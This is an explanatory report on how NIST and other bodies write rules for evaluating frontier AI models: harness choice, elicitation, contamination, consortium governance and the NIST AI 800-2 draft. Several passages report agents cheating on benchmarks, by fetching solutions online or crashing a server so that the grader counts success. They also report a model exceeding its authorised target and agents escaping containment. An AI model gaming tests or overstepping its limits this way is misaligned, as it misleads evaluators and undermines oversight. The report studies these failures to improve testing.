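# How government standards bodies draft evaluation criteria for frontier AI models

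## What has to be agreed before a test result means anything

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Buyers, governments and developers judge these models largely by test scores, and for most of the field's short history each tester set its own rules. Government bodies have now begun to write common rules for how to run a test, how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well, and what to publish afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has released several drafts for public comment. A network of evaluators from nine countries and the European Union has issued a guide, and the EU has a code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. Much of the drafting concerns details that look clerical but can affect a score, as happened in September 2026.

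### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives two scores for the same model on the same test. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, reached 62.7% with the "Standard harness" and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter harness". A harness is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, gives it tools and manages its memory during a test. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the test, ran it with both harnesses itself.

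The test consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to work out what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines the score as a measure of efficiency. For each level, the testers divide the number of actions a typical human finisher needed by the number the model used, then square the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1% for that level. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. Because the score depends on efficiency and level weighting, Astra's 62.7% does not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

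The two harnesses handle memory differently. A game can take hundreds of moves, and each move is a separate request to the model. Under the Standard harness, only the visible notes that the model selects carry over between requests. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to carry over the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense the conversation when it grows too long, which developers call compaction.

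Astra's headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. This hardly matters, because the Provider Adapter still gives 98.6% at "max". It leads by at least 35 points at all six effort settings in ARC Prize's table. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, and the Standard column has at least one odd entry (17.5% at "low" effort, 35.2% with reasoning off), but a gap that large and consistent is not chance variation in a single run.

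OpenAI had complained about the test software before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses older messages. OpenAI argues that its own products run with both features, so a test without them measures a setup its customers never use.

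ARC Prize also has good reasons for a plain interface. Every developer's model gets the same one, and the foundation holds that a truly general intelligence should manage with it. In trials before the launch, it had also seen a tailored harness from a team at Duke University raise the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0.0% on another. That gain seems to reflect human ingenuity about a particular game more than the model's ability. That worry applies less to the Provider Adapter, whose features OpenAI offers to any developer for any task.

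Both figures are correct. The Standard harness measures how models compare through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

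### The terms

ARC-AGI-3 is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. The construct is the ability the tester wants to measure, here something like learning an unfamiliar task from scratch. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so testers have to argue that their tasks are a fair stand-in for it. Much of the disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize is about whether the construct includes deciding what to write down and remember. If it does, the Provider Adapter does some of the model's work for it; otherwise, the Standard harness lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the ability.

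The harness is one part of the protocol, which covers all the choices made in running a test: items, prompts, tools, settings, number of attempts, and scoring. Elicitation means adjusting those choices so that the test shows the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The government evaluators' guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, warns that evaluators who do too little elicitation miss abilities that the model has but does not show under default settings. It also warns against overfitting, which means tuning the prompts until they suit the particular test questions and little else.

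A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. ARC Prize suspects that its older puzzles are contaminated. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of bare numbers, it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code of the ARC puzzles. The prompt did not mention this code. For official ARC-AGI-3 scores, ARC Prize uses unpublished games and requires developers to agree not to retain them. It calls this set "semi-private" because the games still pass through the developers' servers.

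Models can also find the answers during a test. Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents web access in early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published solution from the code-hosting site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

Safeguards are the technical measures a developer uses to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. They hardly matter for puzzle games but matter a great deal in a test of hacking skill, because a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it. In its guide, the Network therefore asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

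A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. OpenAI reports one for Astra in which testers give a model a difficult or impossible task and check whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. These figures are OpenAI's account of its own test. No capability score could have predicted them, since a model that can break into a system may or may not try. Tuning the prompts for the best performance would defeat the purpose of the test, which is to measure ordinary behaviour.

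The harness can also affect such results. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed banks' conduct rules. One model ranked first (93.6% of cases correct) when a reviewing step checked its work, and last (82.1%) when it could find the rules only by searching for them. The exact ranking is uncertain because the error margins of neighbouring models overlap.

In a safeguard test, evaluators attack a model's protections to see whether they hold. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, so its result depends on the people as much as on the model.

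Official bodies do not yet use the same terms. The Network uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". In its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until 6 October, NIST asks the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the four words it abbreviates as TEVV.

### Elicitation, reporting and comparability

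Anyone who drafts rules for these tests has to decide how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities, what they must report, and when two results may be compared. A strict rule on one question makes the others harder to settle.

Liu and Han's data illustrate the conflict between elicitation and comparability. They ran seven models through three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults to repair. On the larger of their two task sets, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with the OpenCode harness than with either of the others. The lower scores coincided with answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. In each model's first run with OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 82.9%, a gap of nearly 13 points. With mini-SWE-agent, they scored 79.3% and 82.7%, a gap of between 3 and 4 points. An evaluator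 who wants to know what Qwen can do should clearly drop OpenCode. But if the evaluator picks the best harness for each model, the test is no longer uniform, and a model can come out ahead because somebody spent longer tuning its setup.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5's score changed by 9.5 points when the harness changed.

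Liu and Han object that nearly all such figures come from single runs, and that ten identical runs of one setup can differ by up to 6 points. On the hardest tasks in their own experiment, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome when they switched harnesses, and the same share changed when they reran the same harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools results from many benchmarks, finds that scores vary about five times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness.

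The stronger claim by Zhang and colleagues looks overstated as a general rule. But there are exceptions, and it is hard to guess whether a harness will raise or lower a given model's score. OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. An evaluator who has tried only one harness cannot tell whether the model is one of the exceptions.

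The Network's guide partly solves this problem by separating how answers are produced from how they are judged. Evaluators should always judge answers with the same criteria and graders, but how strictly they standardise the production of answers (prompts, settings) should depend on what they want to learn. This is sensible, though it leaves production, the harder part to standardise, to the evaluator's discretion. Zhang and colleagues are stricter, accepting a comparison between models only if the evaluator discloses the harness and either uses the same one for every model or tests every model in several harnesses and reports how much of the variation comes from each source.

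The fuller design is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs (two harnesses, each at six effort settings) cost about $358,000 in total for one model, with no repeats. Each run exceeded the $10,000 ceiling in the foundation's own testing policy. Small samples are cheaper, but Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

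Evaluators who tune the test protocol can disclose that they did, but reporting is inconsistent. TNW, relying partly on reporting by *Fortune*, says that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99%. The first number matches ARC Prize's result at "max" effort, so OpenAI most likely switched to the setting with the best score. No rule forbids this, but a reader who sees only the final figure cannot know that it is the best of six. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked up OpenAI's internal hallucination test in the model's technical documentation and could not find even the number of test items.

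Publishing all of a test's questions lets others check the work, but it also makes the questions available as training data for the next generation of models, so the test stops being useful sooner.

### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

NIST is a non-regulatory measurement institute inside the US Department of Commerce. It usually produces test methods and guidance. NIST traces its work on AI evaluation back to automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with developers to evaluate their frontier models, and it convenes a consortium of outside organisations.

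The UK AI Security Institute is a government body whose staff test models themselves and publish their methods, and they depend on developers' cooperation for early access. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and Britain's BSI, and they vote on draft standards. Regulators, such as the European Commission under the AI Act, can demand information and impose fines.

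The documents differ in how binding they are. Nobody is obliged to follow a guideline. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that opened the draft NIST AI 800-2 to comment in January 2026, uses the phrase "voluntary adoption" and is written for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems.

A formal standard has more authority than a guideline because it has passed a vote under a standards organisation's rules, but it remains voluntary until a law, a regulator or a purchase contract refers to it. According to NIST, one purpose of AI standards is to get people to agree on concepts and terminology, because they cannot combine their evaluation methods without that agreement.

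The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that don't sign have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance another way. The code requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result follows from the test and not from a flaw in it), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

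A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they have signed up to it, but it rarely specifies details such as harnesses and effort settings. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. It does not specify those protocols, and the bodies that might supply them are still drafting.

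## The NIST consortium and its task groups

NIST gets some of its outside advice on AI evaluation from a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies. Members sign a research agreement and contribute staff time, data or models, and NIST publishes the results. CAISI tests frontier models under separate agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

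The Consortium has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. By October, ExecutiveGov was calling it the NIST SI Consortium. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new term does not mean the systems are more capable.

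### The first call and the first groups

NIST (2023) called for members to join the Consortium on 2 November 2023, the day after the US government announced its AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain. The institute and the Consortium were part of NIST's response to an executive order that President Biden had signed that week. The legal notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), set nine tasks for the members. One was to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, "with a focus on capabilities that could potentially cause harm". Others concerned test environments, ways to authenticate digital content, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

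NIST advisers Tabassi and Taylor explained the plan to prospective members at a workshop that month. In *A USAISI Workshop*, they pointed to consortia that NIST already ran in biotechnology. One, Genome in a Bottle, characterises a few human genomes so thoroughly that laboratories can check their own sequencing against them. AI evaluation could use similar reference material, though test questions, unlike a genome, lose value once they are public.

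The same slides proposed four working groups: generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluation, and society and technology. The capability group was to cover red-teaming, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. By June 2024 there were five groups. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024) lists them as risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Red-teaming now had its own group, and society and technology was no longer listed. The groups were responsible for carrying out parts of Biden's order.

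NIST first asked for letters of interest by 2 December 2023, then extended the deadline to 15 January 2024. It received more than 600 letters and launched the Consortium on 8 February with more than 200 members. Membership had passed 280 by June. If each letter came from a different organisation, fewer than half of the applicants had become members by then.

NIST published statements from many of the consortium's early members, including Amazon, the California Department of Technology, the Cleveland Clinic, and METR and Apollo Research, two research organisations that evaluate frontier models. The early members also included small firms such as Backpack Healthcare, a children's mental health company, and Civic Hacker, which offered "personnel, software, prototypes, and memos".

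### A vocabulary for agents' tools

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, released in August 2025, bears directly on how evaluators report a test. It came out of a January workshop where about 140 experts discussed the tools that AI agents use. An agent is a model inside software that lets it take actions, such as running code or browsing the web. According to NIST, nobody had yet comprehensively classified these tools.

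Participants suggested seven ways to sort the tools that AI agents use, for example by the harm a tool could do, by how reliably a model can use it, or by how easily an operator can monitor it. NIST developed two of these ideas into tables. The first sorts tools by function. Some help the agent perceive its surroundings (internet search, an internal database), some help it reason (calculators, scratchpads, memory), and some let it act (running code, making phone calls, moving a robotic arm).

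The other table sorts agents by what their tools may change and where they operate. A tool may be read-only, make limited changes, or make changes freely. The environment is either trusted, like a company's own code repository, or untrusted, like the open internet. An agent that only searches the web and writes a report is read-only in an untrusted environment. An agent with full control of a computer in that environment can change almost anything.

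This vocabulary helps readers compare test results, because the tools a model can use are part of a test's protocol. Suppose one laboratory lets a model run code and browse the web during a hacking test, while another gives it only a read-only store of documents. The two scores are for different systems, but a reader can see that only if both laboratories report the tools in the same terms. The document does not recommend which tools an evaluator should provide, and it does not require anyone to report them. The workshop did not settle on one scheme, and NIST invited readers to adapt the tables to their own needs.

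### Six task groups

The Consortium's direction changed with the administration. In mid-2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is party to today's testing agreements. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that the Consortium help industry and government develop a science of AI measurement. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the Consortium, invited new members and replaced the working groups with six task groups.

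| Task group | What it is for |
|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Tools to determine whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use, as draft text for a formal standard |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in ARIA, NIST's programme on the effects of AI |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identifying and ranking the gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science |
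| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Sharing new approaches to measurement and evaluation in this field |

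The Evaluation and Measurement Methods group is the most closely connected to capability evaluation in general. Open problems in that field include how much elicitation is enough and when two scores are comparable. The TEVV and documentation groups cover what testers should do and record, and the chemical and biological group covers one area where a model's abilities could be dangerous.

BENGAL is less relevant to this subject than its name suggests. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so the "bias" and "limitations" in its name are mainly faults that could mislead an analyst. The annotation group is concerned with risks and impacts, which depend on how people use a system as well as on what it can do.

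None of the six task groups in the May plan kept the 2024 title "capability evaluations" or "red-teaming", and only the chemical and biological group restarts an earlier one. The plan therefore had no group devoted to the abilities of frontier models in general. NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated at the end of July, that it expected work to resume "in earnest" only in August 2026.

### Task Group 8

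By October there was a Task Group 8, on "agent capabilities, monitoring and containment". According to ExecutiveGov, its members gave feedback on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, which NIST's centre for frontier AI wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By then the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST's November announcement of a new draft, still used that abbreviation.

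The practices concern an agent that undermines the operator's rules or safeguards by doing something nobody told it to do. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should watch for unexpected activity and shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

This guidance is about running a test safely, while most evaluation guidance is about getting an accurate result. These goals can conflict. A tester who wants to see everything an agent can do will give it powerful tools, long tasks and perhaps no safeguards, each of which makes an escape from the test environment more harmful. But if the agent is tightly contained, its capability score may understate what the same model could do outside containment.

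MeriTalk's November 2026 article *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the group is intended for organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. It says NIST "plans to convene" the group, although members had already commented on the October practices. It also treats guidance on agents that stray outside their task as still to come. The article summarises NIST's report on a May workshop, and NIST most likely wrote the part about these plans before October.

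If the numbering continues from the six groups in May, there should also be a Task Group 7, but its subject is not public. According to NIST's page for applicants, updated on 20 October, only members will receive the complete list of activities, so outsiders learn of a new group only when NIST mentions it. There may also be separate groups for national-security research. NIST alone would decide which members could join those, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the legal notice.

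### How an organisation joins

An applicant first submits a letter of interest by web form, email or post. The letter describes the role the organisation would play, its expertise, and the products, data or services it would bring. It must not contain trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in it as confidential. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes.

NIST then screens the applicant under its "internal processes and procedures". It accepts letters at any time but reviews them in rounds, probably twice a year, according to the legal notice (NIST, 2026). An organisation that missed the summer 2026 round would probably not have joined in time to comment on the October practices. NIST selects among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

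Successful applicants sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The person who signs must have the authority to bind the organisation legally. NIST may offer a different agreement to an organisation that the law bars from signing a CRADA. Existing members do not have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the Consortium's new direction.

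The agreement must also name every participant, including people who help informally or briefly and those who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. A newcomer cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. In July, NIST was holding back changes to project teams until it finished the current round of amendments.

Individuals cannot join the consortium on their own. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply, and one of the first members was Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up that makes software for testing AI systems.

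The page for applicants mentions no membership fee. Members are expected to contribute in kind, with models or data, infrastructure for projects, rooms for workshops, or expertise in at least one listed field. A small organisation can meet the minimum with one employee who has that expertise, and many small organisations were members in 2024.

Taking part regularly is harder for small organizations. A nonprofit with five staff would struggle to follow eight or more groups, while a large developer can assign a specialist to each and has lawyers to handle the amendments. The rule on naming people is also harder for university teams, where students come and go, and for small evaluators that rely on contractors. Frontier developers also have more to offer because they can bring their models.

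First-come selection doesn't correct for any of this, and it favours organisations that follow federal notices closely and can get a letter approved quickly. Its advantage is that NIST cannot easily pick members for their opinions, except perhaps during screening. But the procedure reserves no places for independent evaluators or for the people whom a badly tested model might harm. The 2024 members included developers and their critics, though outsiders do not know which of them came to meetings or influenced a text.

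### The dispute over secrecy

The founding notice promised that the Consortium's work would be "open and transparent". In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published any record of the Consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since the document on agents' tools was public and credited the Consortium. But one short document is little output for more than two years and 280 members, and it does not explain what the five working groups did.

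The amended agreement of 2026 restricts members too, by limiting what they may say publicly about the Consortium. They may use one approved statement, which says that the member is working with NIST on a new measurement science and that NIST does not endorse commercial products or evaluate them through the Consortium. They may also repost NIST's own announcements. They may say nothing else in public about the Consortium, and NIST "will take appropriate action" if they do. Anyone planning an opinion piece or other outside publication must send the draft to NIST, whose public affairs office will "review and clear" it.

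NIST does not say in its answers to members' questions whether the clearance rule applies to every article by a member or only to those that discuss the Consortium. The narrow reading is more plausible, because NIST can hardly expect to approve everything that Amazon or a university publishes about AI. A cautious legal department might still follow the broad reading.

Some of these restrictions have good reasons. Companies like to advertise links to a government laboratory, and a fixed statement with a disclaimer prevents buyers from mistaking membership for approval of a product. Some material is also dangerous to publish, such as the details of a test for knowledge of biological weapons.

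Confidentiality can also make firms more candid. A developer that finds its agents can get around a common method of containment would be more willing to tell a closed group than a meeting with reporters present, because publicity could help attackers, rivals or people preparing lawsuits. Tabassi and Taylor seem to have had something like this in mind in 2023, when they spoke of a "shared space for complex conversations" and of openness "where possible". The expectation is reasonable, but the Consortium's public record is too thin to show whether companies have been more open in private.

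The argument from candour supports closed meetings, but it doesn't explain why NIST keeps the list of groups from the public. NIST can also report what participants said without exposing anybody, as it did for a Consortium workshop in the document on agents' tools. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a similar report on a May 2026 event with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Publishing a short summary after each task group meeting, with no names attached to opinions, would do little to reduce frankness.

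The requirement to clear opinion pieces is the hardest part of the rule to defend. An ordinary confidentiality clause would protect what other members say in meetings while leaving each member free to criticise NIST. Under the present rule, the people who know most about a weak draft may need the drafter's permission to explain its faults publicly, at least if the explanation concerns the Consortium.

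Task Group 8 is meant for the organisations that would have to follow the incident practices. They know which containment measures work, but they also have an interest in keeping the guidance light. ExecutiveGov's report credits the group as a whole, without naming any member or describing the comments. A reader who finds one of the ten practices too lenient therefore can't tell from the report whether members gave good technical reasons for it or simply preferred it.

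### The dispute over purpose

The Consortium's change of direction is clearest in NIST's descriptions of its purpose. In 2023, NIST said the Consortium would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the May 2026 announcement, this became "the development and use of AI", and by October the page for applicants mentioned only "the development of super intelligence (SI)". FedScoop regards the new name and scope, along with the renaming of the AI Safety Institute a year earlier, as part of a move away from safety under President Trump.

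NIST has also changed the expertise it wants from members. The 2023 notice asked for expertise in AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, "socio-technical methodologies" (the study of how people and systems affect each other), and cooperation between people and AI. The list that NIST gave applicants in October 2026 includes none of these but adds security vulnerabilities. Both lists include measurement, governance, testing methods, explainability, and several more general fields.

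NIST says that much of the earlier work will continue, and presents the change as an expansion. The Consortium is now meant to help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in science that uses AI, and promote American AI technology. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, said the agency wanted "to encourage more extraordinary AI technological innovations". The 2023 notice contains nearly the same phrase, alongside the aims of managing risks and protecting the public.

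Adoption was an aim under the old name too. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the AI Safety Institute, gave a presentation alongside Tabassi's in June 2024, with a slide stating that safety leads to trust, trust gives people the confidence to adopt AI, and adoption speeds up innovation. On that view, a reliable test serves both safety and adoption, since a hospital choosing a model and an official worried about its misuse both need to know what it can do.

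Buying a model and assessing its dangers require different tests. A buyer mostly wants to know how the product performs in ordinary use, so testing it with default settings and the usual safeguards may be enough. Someone assessing danger needs to know what a determined user could get out of the model, which takes much more elicitation and often means turning the safeguards off. A consortium that works mainly for buyers could therefore produce sound guidance that is of little use for the most serious risks.

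So far, the task groups do not support the strongest version of the criticism. NIST restarted the group on chemical and biological security, and Task Group 8 deals with agents that escape their operators' control, which is a safety problem whatever NIST calls it. The clearer loss is in work on fairness and AI's effects on society. The society and technology group disappeared from the list under Biden, but NIST still asked members for that expertise in its 2023 notice and no longer does so on its current page.

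Organisations that joined to promote safety now have to decide whether the new terms suit them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said in 2024 that it was joining "to support the creation of safe AI". To stay, it would have to sign an amendment, even though the Consortium's stated aims no longer include supporting safe AI. NIST also warns applicants that the Consortium's activities depend on current government priorities, so a task group that is important to evaluators this year might not survive another change of policy.

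## NIST AI 800-2: guidance on automated benchmarks and the comments on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In an automated benchmark, software runs the tasks and scores the answers, so a test with thousands of attempts needs few staff. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is CAISI's guideline on running such tests. CAISI released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March.

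There seems to be no final version as of early December 2026, so it is too soon to say what the comments changed. CAISI said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation too, and in November it released a draft of one, on uplift. The International Network's July 2026 guide, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), already links to the January draft and recommends it to readers who test AI agents.

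### What CAISI found in its own tests

According to NIST, the draft reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations. CAISI had published part of that experience two months earlier, in November 2025, when two of its staff, Hamin and Edelman, described how agents had cheated in its tests. The pair had built an AI tool to search old transcripts, which record step by step what a model wrote and did. They count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, so that solving the task no longer shows the intended skill.

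Hamin and Edelman distinguish two types of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model gets hold of the answer during the test. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string called a flag, and some models searched the web for the flag or a walkthrough. On SWE-bench Verified, some looked up a newer version of the software to see how its programmers had fixed the bug. In "grader gaming", the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. CVE-Bench, one of CAISI's internal tests, requires agents to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. Some agents instead overloaded the server until it crashed, and the scoring software counted this as a success.

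The tool found successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs, 0.3% of the SWE-bench Verified logs (both types together) and 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs. These are lower bounds, since the tool can miss cases. Rates also differed between models. On Cybench, NIST found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used online solutions in three cases, OpenAI's o3 in one, and nine other models in none. Because this kind of cheating raises one model's score but not its rivals', even a low average rate can distort a close comparison. The rate also depends on the setup, and was far higher in Liu and Han's early runs with web access.

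Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts for cheating, closing loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing on which tools agents may use for each benchmark. The January 2026 draft also covers cheating, including by models that search for answers online.

CAISI asked the public six questions: which practices matter most, which are missing, which are established and which are only emerging, what is wrong or unclear, which terms need a shared definition, and when another kind of test would be more useful. The distinction between established and emerging practices matters because an evaluator can more easily justify skipping a practice that NIST calls emerging.

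### The draft's three parts, applied to a purchase

The draft has nine practices in three parts, plus a glossary. One intended use is government purchasing. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that in March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, announced that CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI agent to repair faults in its payment software and has narrowed the choice to two models, A and B.

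The evaluator first writes down how it will use the result and which ability it wants to measure, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. For example, an agency choosing between two products might want to measure "repairing faults in a large, old program without breaking anything else". The agency also has to decide whether it cares about average or worst-case behaviour, because a repair that silently corrupts payment records might matter more to it than a few points of average performance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft lists worst-case measurement as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments.

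The next step is to choose benchmarks and record what each one measures, and whether it measures the construct directly or is a proxy. SWE-bench Verified would be a proxy here, since its faults come from public open-source software. The agency could get closer to its construct with 200 faults from its own records for which it already knows a correct repair. These are private, so the models were probably not trained on them. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), from a French-language cybersecurity site, reports one safeguard for public benchmarks, the "canary string", which is a unique sequence of characters placed in the test files. If a model can reproduce it, the files were probably in its training data.

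Automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with answers that software can check. The agency's test can show whether a repair passes the existing software checks, but people need to look at some of the repairs to judge whether the agency's programmers will find the new code readable. Benchmark users often don't think through what their tests can show. NIST lists construct validity among the field's open problems because claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measured.

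The draft gives four principles for designing a test protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). Comparability and performance optimisation conflict over the choice of harness. The agency can use external validity to decide, testing both models in the single harness it plans to use in daily work.

It then fixes and records the settings, including reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Agents also need a budget, or one model may win by working longer. DCOD's example is a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output combined (a token is a word or part of a word). The Box Commons, a small standards group, praises the draft's advice on budgets and on when to stop an open-ended task in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

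Internet access is one of the settings that matter most, according to Smith. The agency's programmers have it, so a test without it is less realistic. But an agent with web access might look up the fix for a fault in an open-source component, or send private code to an outside site. The agency could allow access only to a stored copy of the technical manuals. Before the full run, it should debug the test, for example by checking that the known correct repairs get full marks.

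**Analysis and reporting.** The draft calls for a measure of uncertainty with each score, a subject NIST covers at length in a companion document, AI 800-3. Suppose model A repairs 156 of the 200 faults (78%) and model B repairs 148 (74%). With 200 faults and one attempt at each, a four-point gap could easily be chance. If B costs half as much to run, the agency has a good reason to buy B.

CAISI also wants evaluators to share the details of the test, consider reporting results for each item as well as the total, and qualify their claims. The agency might report that the two models performed about equally on 200 past faults in its payment software, with a given harness and budget and no web access. It could not claim that A is the better programmer. The draft lists releasing transcripts as another emerging practice, but this agency could hardly publish them because they would contain its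 payment code.

### The Princeton comment: reliability

The Princeton researchers approve of the draft's structure but want CAISI to add reliability throughout. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the same 30% of tasks every time from one that fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. An operator can keep the first model away from the tasks it fails, but can't do so with the second.

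Their comment is based on their own study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). At the time of the comment, the study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs. The current version covers 15 models on two benchmarks. The team borrowed its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and defined twelve measures of reliability.

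| Property | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task agree in their outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions, and in cost and time |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the tester rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
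| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule set in advance, and how severe the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, for example, the researchers run each task five times and take p, the share of attempts that succeed. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if all attempts agree and 0 if they split evenly, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks scores 1, while one with a 70% chance on every task scores 0.4², or 0.16.

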